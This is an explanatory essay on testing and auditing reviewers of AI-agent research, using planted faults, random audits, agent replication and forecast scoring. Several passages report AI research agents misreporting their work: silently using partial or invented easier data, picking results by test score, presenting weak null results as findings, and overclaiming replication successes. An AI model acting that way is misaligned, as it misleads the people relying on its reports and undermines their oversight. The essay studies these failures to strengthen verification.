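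Queen and colleagues avoided this ambiguity in a second test, which involved no human reviewers. They took 50 claims from the final report of a project on classifying stars and altered 25, for example by inflating a number or removing a caveat. An AI auditor then judged whether each claim was supported. They scored the auditor with F1, which combines the share of altered claims it caught with the share of the claims it flagged that had been altered. A perfect score is 1.

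The auditor scored 0.965 with DiscoveryAgent's records and 0.268 with only the altered report. It also did less well with the records of two other systems, where the evidence was scattered. For one of those systems, all three auditors failed to notice the deletion of a warning about using the same data to choose a model and to evaluate it.

The auditor's high score and the reviewers' low scores come from different projects, so they are not directly comparable. The tasks also differed, because the auditor had to give a verdict on each claim in a numbered list, while the reviewers had to decide where to look. A laboratory might help reviewers miss less by having an agent first list every claim in a paper and the evidence for it.

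### Faults that the final paper leaves out

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) examined why research is so hard to check from the paper alone. They studied Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that carry out machine-learning research and write it up. The researchers invented a task in which a model must sort strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, so that the systems could not have seen the answers in their training data.

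They also arranged the data so that certain faults would be visible. In one experiment they reversed 20% or 30% of the labels at random. A model that had learned the rule perfectly would then score only 80% or 70%, and a score well above that limit would mean something had gone wrong. In five of 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported a score above the limit, including three scores of 100%. The system had often used only part of the data or made up an easier dataset, and the finished paper did not always mention this. It had not looked at the test answers.

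Luo and colleagues also tested how the systems choose which result to report. They gave each system five versions of an experiment and altered the test scores so that the version with the worst training and validation results scored best on the test. The AI Scientist v2 chose that version 49% of the time, up from 0% with unaltered scores. Agent Laboratory chose it 10% of the time, up from 1%. A system that selects results by their test scores will report scores that are partly luck. A reader of the paper sees only the chosen version and cannot know that there were four others.

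Luo and colleagues then asked a language model to judge whether research contained such faults. It was right 51% of the time when given only the finished paper, about the same as guessing, and 74% of the time when also given the logs and code. The auditor was again a machine, so the figures may not apply to people, and newer models might do better. But a human reviewer who reads only the paper has the same difficulty, because it doesn't contain the evidence of these faults, and practice on finished papers wouldn't teach them to detect a discarded experiment. Tests for reviewers should therefore include the logs and code they would normally have.

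### Questions that the experts have already answered

Planted errors are less useful for testing whether a reviewer can recognise research that is competent but inconclusive. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used a different kind of known answer in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, with a method called shadow evaluation. They found researchers who had written papers for the NeurIPS conference but not yet made them public. For each paper, an agent received the main research question, six days, $3,000 of model use and computing power for experiments. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

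The agent could not look up the answers because they were unpublished. The authors had spent months on the same question, so they could judge the agent's progress far better than an ordinary reviewer. Ordinary conference reviews are unreliable. When NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated.

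Both agent papers clearly failed, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents had done all the engineering without help, and their first ideas resembled the authors' own. But they tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets, found no effect, and presented this as a substantive finding, even though the experiments were too weak to detect an effect. A reviewer could easily miss this mistake because the code works and the numbers are correct.

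Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that the authors knew an AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approach. The study covered only two papers, although a second agent system failed in much the same way when tried on one of them. The grades are also expert opinions, not ground truth such as a biopsy result.

The study tested agents, but a laboratory could use the same material to test reviewers. It would give the agents a question that its own staff had already answered, then ask a reviewer who did not know the answer whether to accept the agents' paper. The staff's verdict would be ready within days, and any faults would be ones that agents really make. The laboratory would also need some successful papers, to check that reviewers do not simply reject everything. The agents in the study regularly sent drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance. Their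 agreement with the human experts, who rejected both final papers, therefore does not show that they can tell good papers from bad.

### Working out a reviewer's scores

Suppose a laboratory tests a reviewer on 40 results, of which 12 have a planted fault and 28 are sound. The reviewer accepts or rejects each one, names the fault in any they reject, and states how confident they are in each decision. They reject nine of the faulty results and four of the sound ones.

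sensitivity = faulty results caught ÷ all faulty results = 9 ÷ 12 = 75%

false-alarm rate = sound results rejected ÷ all sound results = 4 ÷ 28 = 14%

Specificity is 100% minus the false-alarm rate, or 86%. To measure calibration, the laboratory groups the 40 decisions by stated confidence and compares the confidence in each group with how often the reviewer was right.

| Stated confidence | Decisions | Correct | Share correct |
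|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 20 | 17 | 85% |
| 80% | 12 | 10 | 83% |
| 60% | 8 | 6 | 75% |

The reviewer's average confidence is 83.5%, which nearly matches the 82.5% of decisions (33 of 40) that are correct. But they are overconfident when they feel nearly certain and underconfident when they feel unsure.

These figures are imprecise. At 95% confidence, nine out of 12 is consistent with a true sensitivity from 47% to 91%, and four out of 28 with a false-alarm rate from 6% to 31%. A reviewer who is right 95% of the time would make three or more mistakes in 20 decisions about 8% of the time, so even the apparent overconfidence might be bad luck. Repeating the test with new cases would narrow the ranges in days, while waiting for real errors would take years.

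The single-paper format that Queen and colleagues used can't produce all of these scores. It gives a sensitivity, since the number of planted errors is known. But a false-alarm rate requires a known number of sound items that the reviewer could have wrongly rejected, and a paper doesn't divide naturally into items. Giving reviewers separate results or a numbered list of claims solves this problem, as long as somebody has checked that the items labelled sound are correct.

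### Planted faults and natural ones

A high score on planted errors is useful only if reviewers would also find the errors that agents make on their own. In the DiscoveryAgent test, every planted error was a mismatch between the paper and the records, so a reviewer could in principle have found them all by checking each statement against the code. The DeepSpeed fault caused no such mismatch. The affected papers accurately reported the scores the software produced, but those scores were wrong, so a reviewer might do very well on the DiscoveryAgent test and still approve the LUFFY comparison.

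Whoever plants the errors also decides how hard they are to find. Queen and colleagues removed the easiest errors and the nearly impossible ones, so the reviewers' 9.7% applies to the errors in between. Test designers can at least include many types of error. *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents*, a pilot trial with trainee doctors, used five papers, each with ten errors based on a set curriculum in statistics and research methods. A laboratory could base its list on errors that have affected its field, such as weak baselines, leaked test data and results chosen after the fact.

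Tests could also use real errors. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, a benchmark from 2025, collected 83 published papers with 91 errors serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. The best AI system of the time found 21.1% of them, and only 6.1% of the errors it reported were on the list. Current models are far more capable, but the collection could be used to test human reviewers. A laboratory could also rerun an old experiment with both a faulty and a repaired version of DeepSpeed, and include both results in a test. Reviewers who had heard of the fault would have to skip those cases.

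Real errors are a biased sample too, because somebody found each of them. Radiology's test sets have the same limitation. They contain cancers that a biopsy confirmed, but the "normal" cases could include a slow-growing tumour that nobody noticed for two years, and a reader who spotted it would be marked wrong.

### When faults are commoner than in practice

A third of the cases in a BREAST test are cancers, compared with less than 1% in screening. A high proportion of cancers tends to raise radiologists' sensitivity and lower their specificity, which Trieu and colleagues call "context bias". In the study by Lewis and colleagues, BreastScreen Australia's readers correctly passed about 78 to 80% of the normal cases. In real screening, Australian services recall only 3.4% of women at a repeat visit, so they must pass about 97% of those without cancer. Some of this gap may arise because a second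 reader also helps decide real recalls, or because the normal cases in the test are harder than usual.

Even if a reviewer behaves in exactly the same way at work, some of the test results will not carry over. In the example of 40 results, 30% were faulty. The share of the reviewer's rejections that are justified depends on this base rate:

justified share = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

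In the test, nine of the 13 rejections (69%) were justified. If only 10% of the laboratory's real results are faulty, that share falls to 37%, so most of the results the reviewer rejects will be sound. Acceptances become more reliable, with about 3% of accepted results faulty, compared with three of 27 (11%) in the test. A reviewer who learned from the test how confident to be would therefore be too sure of their rejections at work and not sure enough of their acceptances. The laboratory can correct for this if it has a reasonable estimate of the real base rate, which the test cannot provide.

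A laboratory could also hide planted faults among a reviewer's ordinary work, at a rate closer to the natural one. Reviewers would know that some results contained planted faults but not which ones, and would learn the answer immediately after each decision. Getting a usable score this way takes longer. If one result in 20 has a planted fault, a reviewer has to judge 240 results to see 12 planted faults, which is more than a year's work for the reviewer in the earlier example. The laboratory must also keep a reliable list of the planted faults and remove each one before anybody uses the result.

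### When reviewers know it is a test

The *BMJ* told its reviewers that the papers were part of a study, and did not pay them. Schroter and colleagues thought this might have made some reviewers careless and others unusually careful. Some reviewers may have stopped looking once they had found enough errors to reject the paper. Others searched for the topic and found the original article. A few of these assumed that a published paper must be good, while others realised that somebody had tampered with their copy and looked harder for errors.

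The evidence that people behave differently in tests is mixed. *Effect of Blinding and Unmasking on the Quality of Peer Review* (van Rooyen, Godlee and colleagues, 1998) found no apparent Hawthorne effect among journal reviewers, meaning that being in a study did not seem to change how they worked. In radiology, BreastScreen Australia's readers found 85% of the cancer cases when they took the BREAST test at conference workshops and 78% when they took it at their clinics. The workshops were quiet, with colleagues nearby and few interruptions, but the readers who attended them may have been better to begin with. Lewis and colleagues found no significant difference between the settings among 13 readers who took tests in both, but the group may have been too small to detect one.

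In both comparisons, the tests had no consequences for the people who took them. If a laboratory used the scores to decide whose sign-off counted, reviewers would have a reason to spend longer on anything that looked like a test case and to reject it more often. The laboratory could make the scores harder to inflate by hiding the planted faults in ordinary work and by counting false alarms as well as missed faults, since a reviewer could otherwise get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

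## Random audits, replication and scored forecasts

A test on prepared cases measures how well reviewers find planted faults. To learn how often reviewers are wrong about the laboratory's own results, someone has to establish whether some of those results are correct. The laboratory can do this itself instead of waiting for other groups to happen to do it.

### Choosing results by lot

In a random audit, a laboratory picks some of its accepted results at random, and someone other than the original reviewer checks each one in depth. The auditor might read the code, retrain the baseline and compare its scores with published ones.

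Suppose auditors check 60 accepted results and find no faults. If 5% of all accepted results were faulty, the chance of drawing 60 sound ones would be 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%. A rate above 5% would make a clean audit less likely still, so the laboratory can say with 95% confidence that its error rate is below about 5%. For n audits without a fault, the general formula is:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n

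If the 60 audited results come from one reviewer's 200 accepted results, they are a large share of the total, so the limit is slightly lower, at eight faulty results, or 4%. A clean audit can still miss faulty results. At a true error rate of 1%, 60 audits would find no errors 55% of the time.

At the 10% rate assumed for the reviewer in the earlier example, 60 audits would find six faults on average. Finding six would put the true rate between about 5% and 20%. That range is wide, but much narrower than the 0.3% to 66% a reviewer could infer from waiting a year and hearing of one error.

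These figures assume that auditors find every fault in the results they check. If they find only half, a clean audit limits the error rate to about 10% instead of 5%. Automated checkers could help. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tested such checkers on policy evaluation research. In early 2025 the checkers found around 30% of known errors, and in July 2026 the best one found 99% in tests with a single error. The 99% figure does not count false alarms, and natural faults may be harder to find than the ones in the test.

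Choosing results to audit at random removes the bias of partial verification, because a result's chance of being checked doesn't depend on how famous or surprising it is, or on whether anyone tried to build on it. On average, faults are therefore as common in the sample as among all accepted results. The laboratory also doesn't have to guess what share of faults will be retested, because it sets the share of results to audit. It should draw the sample after sign-off, so that reviewers can't take extra care over the results that will be audited.

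Auditing some rejected results too would show how many faults the reviewer catches. Suppose a reviewer accepts 200 results and rejects 40, and auditors find six faults in 60 of the accepted results and 15 in 20 of the rejected ones. Scaled up to all 240 results, the reviewer missed an estimated 20 faults and caught 30, a sensitivity of 60%. The reviewer also accepted about 180 of 190 sound results, a specificity of 95%.

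Some results may be impossible to check. *AutoSOTA*, a collection of work by automated research agents, contains 188 repositories. *Beyond the Text* (2026) classed 92 of them as unverifiable, 79 because a dataset or trained model was unavailable. If 29 of a laboratory's 60 audits could not be completed for such reasons and the other 31 found no faults, the 95% limit would rise to 9% and would apply only to checkable results. Quietly replacing the 29 with easier cases would hide the problem. The laboratory should report the 29 separately, because missing files may be more common in careless work.

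Gusev and Bernal Neira assume that auditing each item takes three working days, so 60 audits would take 180 days, most of one person's working year. Halving the width of an estimate's uncertainty range takes about four times as many audits. A large laboratory that needed only its overall error rate could spread 60 audits over all its reviewers.

A laboratory can save work by stopping audits early if it sets the stopping rule in advance. If the first ten audits find four faults, the true rate is almost certainly above 5%, because a 5% rate would produce that result only about once in 1,000 times. Without a rule, a manager could stop as soon as the figures looked good, which would make the error rate seem lower than it is.

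Gusev and Bernal Neira propose random audits of work that AI reviewers have approved. Experts would check a random sample of the approved claims, publish the error rate and repeat the audit whenever the models change. A field could let AI reviewers judge a given kind of result once audits showed that they did no worse than people, and return the job to people if a later audit showed that they did worse. The same method would work for human reviewers.

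Repeating the audit for each new model adds to the work. A laboratory that changed models every two months and did 60 audits each time would need 1,080 working days a year, or about five full-time auditors. It would probably have to accept wider ranges, or audit most often where a mistake would do the most harm and weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

### Repeating experiments with agents

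Rerunning the original code would have repeated the DeepSpeed fault. Reimplementing the method independently from the paper's description could have exposed it, but people rarely have time to do that. If agents could do it reliably, a laboratory could replicate far more results than it could audit by hand.

In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested four AI models on 100 papers from the NeurIPS 2025 conference. For each paper, they chose one reported number in advance and set how close the model's result had to be. They then sorted the papers by what the original researchers had released.

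| Material released | What the agent had to do | Best agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | Run the experiment | 41% |
| Code and data | Train the model first | 27% |
| Data only | Write the code from the paper | 15% |

Failed runs used only 29% of their computing allowance on average, so a shortage of computing power does not explain the low rates. In 63 of the 400 runs, the agent wrote the method itself without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. Agents that successfully rebuilt a method usually made that check before they used much computing time.

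The study left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of their cost, so the strongest models would probably do better. Salunkhe and colleagues say that recent models have nearly solved CORE-Bench, an older benchmark that uses only papers whose code is known to work. People also struggle to reproduce papers. In a long-running effort from before 2020, one researcher reproduced 162 of 255 papers without using the original code.

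Agents judged their own success unreliably. They claimed to have reproduced 128 results, but a separate model that examined the logs and outputs confirmed only 73. One agent claimed 43 successes and had 10, while the best agent claimed 19 and had 27. A reviewer therefore needs to see the evidence behind a replication report, just as with the original experiment.

A failed replication by such an agent is weak evidence of a fault. Suppose 10% of a laboratory's results are faulty, and an agent reproduces 41% of the sound ones and none of the faulty ones. Out of 100 results, it will fail to reproduce the ten faulty ones and 53 of the 90 sound ones, so a failure raises the chance of a fault only from 10% to 16%. If the agent reproduced 90% of the sound results, a failure would raise that chance to 53%. In either case, a confirmed success is valuable evidence that a result is sound.

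The runs cost an average of $12.21 each, so trying to replicate each of a reviewer's 200 results once would cost about $2,400. But with the less reliable agent, about 126 attempts would fail. Even at one day per failure, someone would spend more than half a working year investigating them, and most would turn out to be the agent's fault. A laboratory's agents should do better on its own experiments, because it has the code, data and models, but investigating false alarms may still cost more than running the replications.

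*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) describes a replication agent, Faraday, that failed to replicate several papers whose results the researchers had good reason to trust. The researchers warn against treating these failures as evidence against the original work.

A conference tried to separate such failures from real problems before publishing its papers. Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026) describe in *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* how agents checked 133 tables and figures in 36 papers, with up to 30 minutes for each. Researchers first filled in a checklist with the command that produced each result, how long it took and what could not be reproduced.

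In 85 of the 133 checks, the code produced no usable output. Only 17 of these failures led to a request for an explanation or a repair. The other 68 had an acceptable reason, such as private data or an experiment too long for the time limit. Three of the 48 successful runs also led to a request. The conference closed all 20 cases after the researchers replied and human reviewers checked again, although it never fully reproduced some of the results.

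The checklist made the agent less likely to call for action. When Dong and colleagues repeated the checks on the ten papers with open cases, the agent called for the researchers to act in 58% of its assessments with the checklist and 72% without it. The checklist may have prevented false alarms, but it could also have led the agent to excuse real faults, and it is impossible to tell which from the percentages alone. The repeat audits took a median of 40 minutes per paper.

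Large-scale replication also produces disagreements. In a 19-day event, 1,221 people used coding agents to test claims from 2,226 papers accepted at the ICML 2026 conference. Abid's summary, *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, reports that an automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and at least one falsified or contested claim in 23%. For 242 papers, independent teams got conflicting results.

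Some of the faults were real, including an error in a theorem and a paper whose code used a different formula from its theory. Other apparent refutations turned out on review to be wrong. Dong and colleagues describe one in which the replication had compared running times in different units. Hugging Face, which ran the event, let participants pick their papers, so the 23% is not an error rate for the conference.

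Testing one specific doubt can be more efficient than repeating a whole study. In *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026), agents wrote and reviewed each other's studies. Agents that read only the text objected to 11 of 16 flawed drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, so the objection barely distinguished the two. An editor then turned 276 criticisms into short programs and ran them on the original data. These tests overturned the study's main conclusion for 77 of 156 major criticisms and 24 of 120 minor ones. A reviewer who doubts a result could ask an agent for such a test before signing off.

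Researchers also have a better chance of publishing replications than before. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* invites reproducibility papers for an official conference track, including replications that confirm the original result and replications that use AI.

### Estimating the faults that nobody found

A laboratory can also ask two people to review the same project without seeing each other's notes. Suppose the first finds 12 faults, the second finds ten, and six faults are on both lists. Together they have found 16. The second reviewer caught half of the first reviewer's 12 faults. If that reviewer catches half of all faults, the ten they found are half of the total:

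estimated total = 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20

About four faults probably remain unseen. Ecologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and count how many in the next catch are marked.

The overlap also gives the reviewers quick feedback on their sensitivity. By this estimate, the first catches 60% of faults and the second 50%, and within days both can study the ones they missed. The counts are small, so the true number of faults could easily be anywhere from 16 to about 25.

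Someone must confirm each fault before counting it. If four of the first reviewer's 12 findings were false alarms, the estimate should have been 8 × 10 ÷ 6, or about 13. The reviewers also need to look for the same kinds of fault. If one concentrates on statistics and the other on code, their lists will overlap little and the estimate will be too high.

Shared blind spots instead make the estimate too low, which is more dangerous because the project looks safer than it is. Suppose the project also has 20 faults of a kind that neither reviewer knows to look for. Their lists won't change, so the estimate will still be 20 when the true total is 40. Double reading of mammograms has the same weakness.

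Even a moderate tendency to miss the same things can make the estimate inaccurate, and AI reviewers seem to have a strong tendency to do so. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine language models from seven model families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. Each model was wrong about a third of the time. If the models had made their mistakes independently, a majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. It was right 72.0% of the time, almost the same as the best single model (71.8%).

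All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, when chance would have produced fewer than one such case. Even when they agreed unanimously, they were right only 90.9% of the time. Kohli used a standard formula to work out how many independent votes the panel was worth:

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the judges err independently and 1 if they always err together. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the formula gives 2.18. Adding more judges of the same kind would never raise this above about 2.6.

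People disagree on some of the questions, so a model that gave the minority answer was not always clearly wrong. But other studies have found similar losses. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten AI judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones, and errors were more strongly correlated between models of the same family (0.53) than between models of different families (0.34).

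The overlap estimate could miss most of the remaining faults if reviewers' misses were correlated at Kohli's figure of 0.391. In a project with 20 faults, two reviewers who catch 60% and 50% of them would both find six on average if their misses were independent. With Kohli's correlation, they would both find about eight, and the estimated total would fall to 15. Since they would have found 14 faults between them, the laboratory would think only one remained when there were six.

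A second reviewer is therefore most useful if they work differently from the first. A laboratory could pair a person with an AI system, use models from different developers, or have one reviewer read the analysis while the other rebuilds it from the raw data. The laboratory should treat the estimate as a minimum unless it has good evidence that its reviewers miss different things.

### Scoring a reviewer's forecasts

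Audits and replications can also test a reviewer's calibration if the reviewer states beforehand how likely each result is to hold up. The laboratory must define success in advance, for example as an improvement at least half as large as the original in an independent reimplementation. Otherwise the reviewer can argue afterwards about whether a disappointing replication failed.

The usual way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950:

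Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the result replicates and 0 if it does not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Suppose a reviewer makes five forecasts:

| Stated chance of replication | Replicated? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | Yes | 0.01 |
| 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
| 70% | Yes | 0.09 |
| 60% | No | 0.36 |
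| 30% | No | 0.09 |

The squared errors add up to 0.59, so the Brier score is 0.118. If the reviewer had said 95% instead of 60% for the fourth result, the score would have been 0.227, nearly twice as bad.

Exaggerating confidence increases a reviewer's error on average. A reviewer who believes that a result has an 80% chance of replicating can expect a squared error of 0.16 by forecasting 80%. Forecasting 100% would raise the expected error to 0.20, because the squared error would be 1 in the one case in five where the result failed to replicate.

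The score rewards accuracy as well as calibration. In the earlier example, Ann, who gave every result a 90% chance of being sound, would score 0.09. Bob, who was 99% sure of each verdict and right 94 times in 100, would get a better score of about 0.059 despite being overconfident. Ann's score looks good only because most of the results were sound, so a laboratory should compare each reviewer with someone who always states the base rate. It would also need more than 100 tested results to tell Ann and Bob apart, because after 100 the gap between their scores would be only about as large as its standard error and could be luck.

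Researchers have tried to forecast the results of large projects that repeated published experiments. Gusev and Bernal Neira note that such projects reproduced 36% of results in psychology and 61% in experimental economics. Before the outcomes were known, the organisers of several projects surveyed other researchers and ran prediction markets. In these markets, people traded contracts that paid out if a result replicated, so the price showed roughly how likely the traders thought replication was.

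*Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola et al., 2021) pooled prediction-market and survey forecasts of whether 103 findings from four projects in the social and behavioural sciences would replicate. The markets were right 73% of the time, counting a price above 50% as a prediction that the finding would replicate. About half of the findings replicated, so guessing would have been right about half the time. The correlation with outcomes was 0.58 for market prices and 0.56 for average survey answers.

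Researchers therefore have some ability to predict which results will hold up, though they still make many mistakes. A simple survey does almost as well as a prediction market, so a laboratory with too few reviewers to run a market can ask each of them for a probability instead.

The forecasts can also be too optimistic overall. In the economics project, which Camerer, Dreber and colleagues reported in 2016, the average market price implied that 75% of the results would replicate, but only 61% did. In a 2018 project on experiments from Nature and Science, the corresponding figures were 63% and 62%. Reviewers of AI experiments would need to have their own forecasts scored, because psychologists' and economists' skill at judging their colleagues' studies may not carry over to judging work by agents.

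The agents' own confidence cannot yet replace these checks. Google DeepMind's essay praises AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, for reporting a confidence level for each part of a prediction, but describes calibrated confidence in more open-ended scientific reasoning as an unsolved problem. A laboratory could also have agents make forecasts and score those forecasts against the same results as the reviewers' forecasts.

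Forecasts take very little effort to collect, so reviewers can give one for every result. The laboratory should score the forecasts for results that the audit selects at random. If it scored only the forecasts for results that somebody happened to retest, the scores would have the same bias as the reviewer's ordinary record.

### A record that late discoveries can reach

Even with these methods, some faults will surface years after sign-off. Recording the reviewer's reasoning at sign-off keeps it from being forgotten or distorted by hindsight.

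He, Liu and Chen (2026), in *From Prose to Properties*, build on an existing format for recording research by agents. For each claim, the format gives the statement, the conditions under which it should hold, what would prove it false, its current status, the supporting experiments and the other claims it depends on. He, Liu and Chen added automatic tests of whether the evidence supports the claim. They could set up such tests for only 54 of 243 claims, but the tests exposed errors in two published papers. In each paper, a sentence contradicted its own table, and the researchers confirmed the error.

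A sign-off record needs similar information about the claim, as well as the reviewer's reasoning. An invented example might look like this:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Method A beats standard fine-tuning by 3 points on five mathematics benchmarks, for one 7-billion-parameter model |
| What would count against it | A gain below 1.5 points in an independent reimplementation |
| Checks made | Reran the evaluation; compared the baseline with one published score |
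| Checks not made | Did not retrain the baseline in other software |
| Confidence | 85% that the claim would survive reimplementation |
| Faults considered | Leaked test questions (searched, none found); weak baseline (2 points below the published score, put down to less training data) |
| Versions | Agent model, software libraries, settings, data and random seeds |
| Used by | Two later experiments and one product decision |
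| Reviewer and date | The person to tell if a fault emerges |

Suppose someone discovers 14 months later that one of the software libraries had been damaging the baseline. The laboratory can use this record to notify the reviewer and the people responsible for the two experiments and the product. If a corrected rerun shows a gain of only half a point, the 85% forecast gets a squared error of 0.72.

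The other entries in the record show what to learn from the mistake. This reviewer noticed the weak baseline but explained it away, so in future they should test such an explanation before accepting it. If the record had not mentioned the baseline, the lesson would have been to compare baselines more carefully. If the baseline had matched every published score, the reviewer might have had no reasonable way to notice the fault, and the laboratory would do better to improve its software tests than to blame the reviewer.

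Many AI research systems do not keep enough information for this. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, found that 83% of such systems released their code but only 38% released the random seeds and the logs of what the agent ran. Without the logs, a reviewer can see from the code what an agent could have done, but not whether it produced the reported number. A laboratory can have its software save the versions, seeds and logs automatically, so the reviewer only has to record the judgments. It should keep the same record for rejected results, because an audit or another group's success may later show that one was sound.
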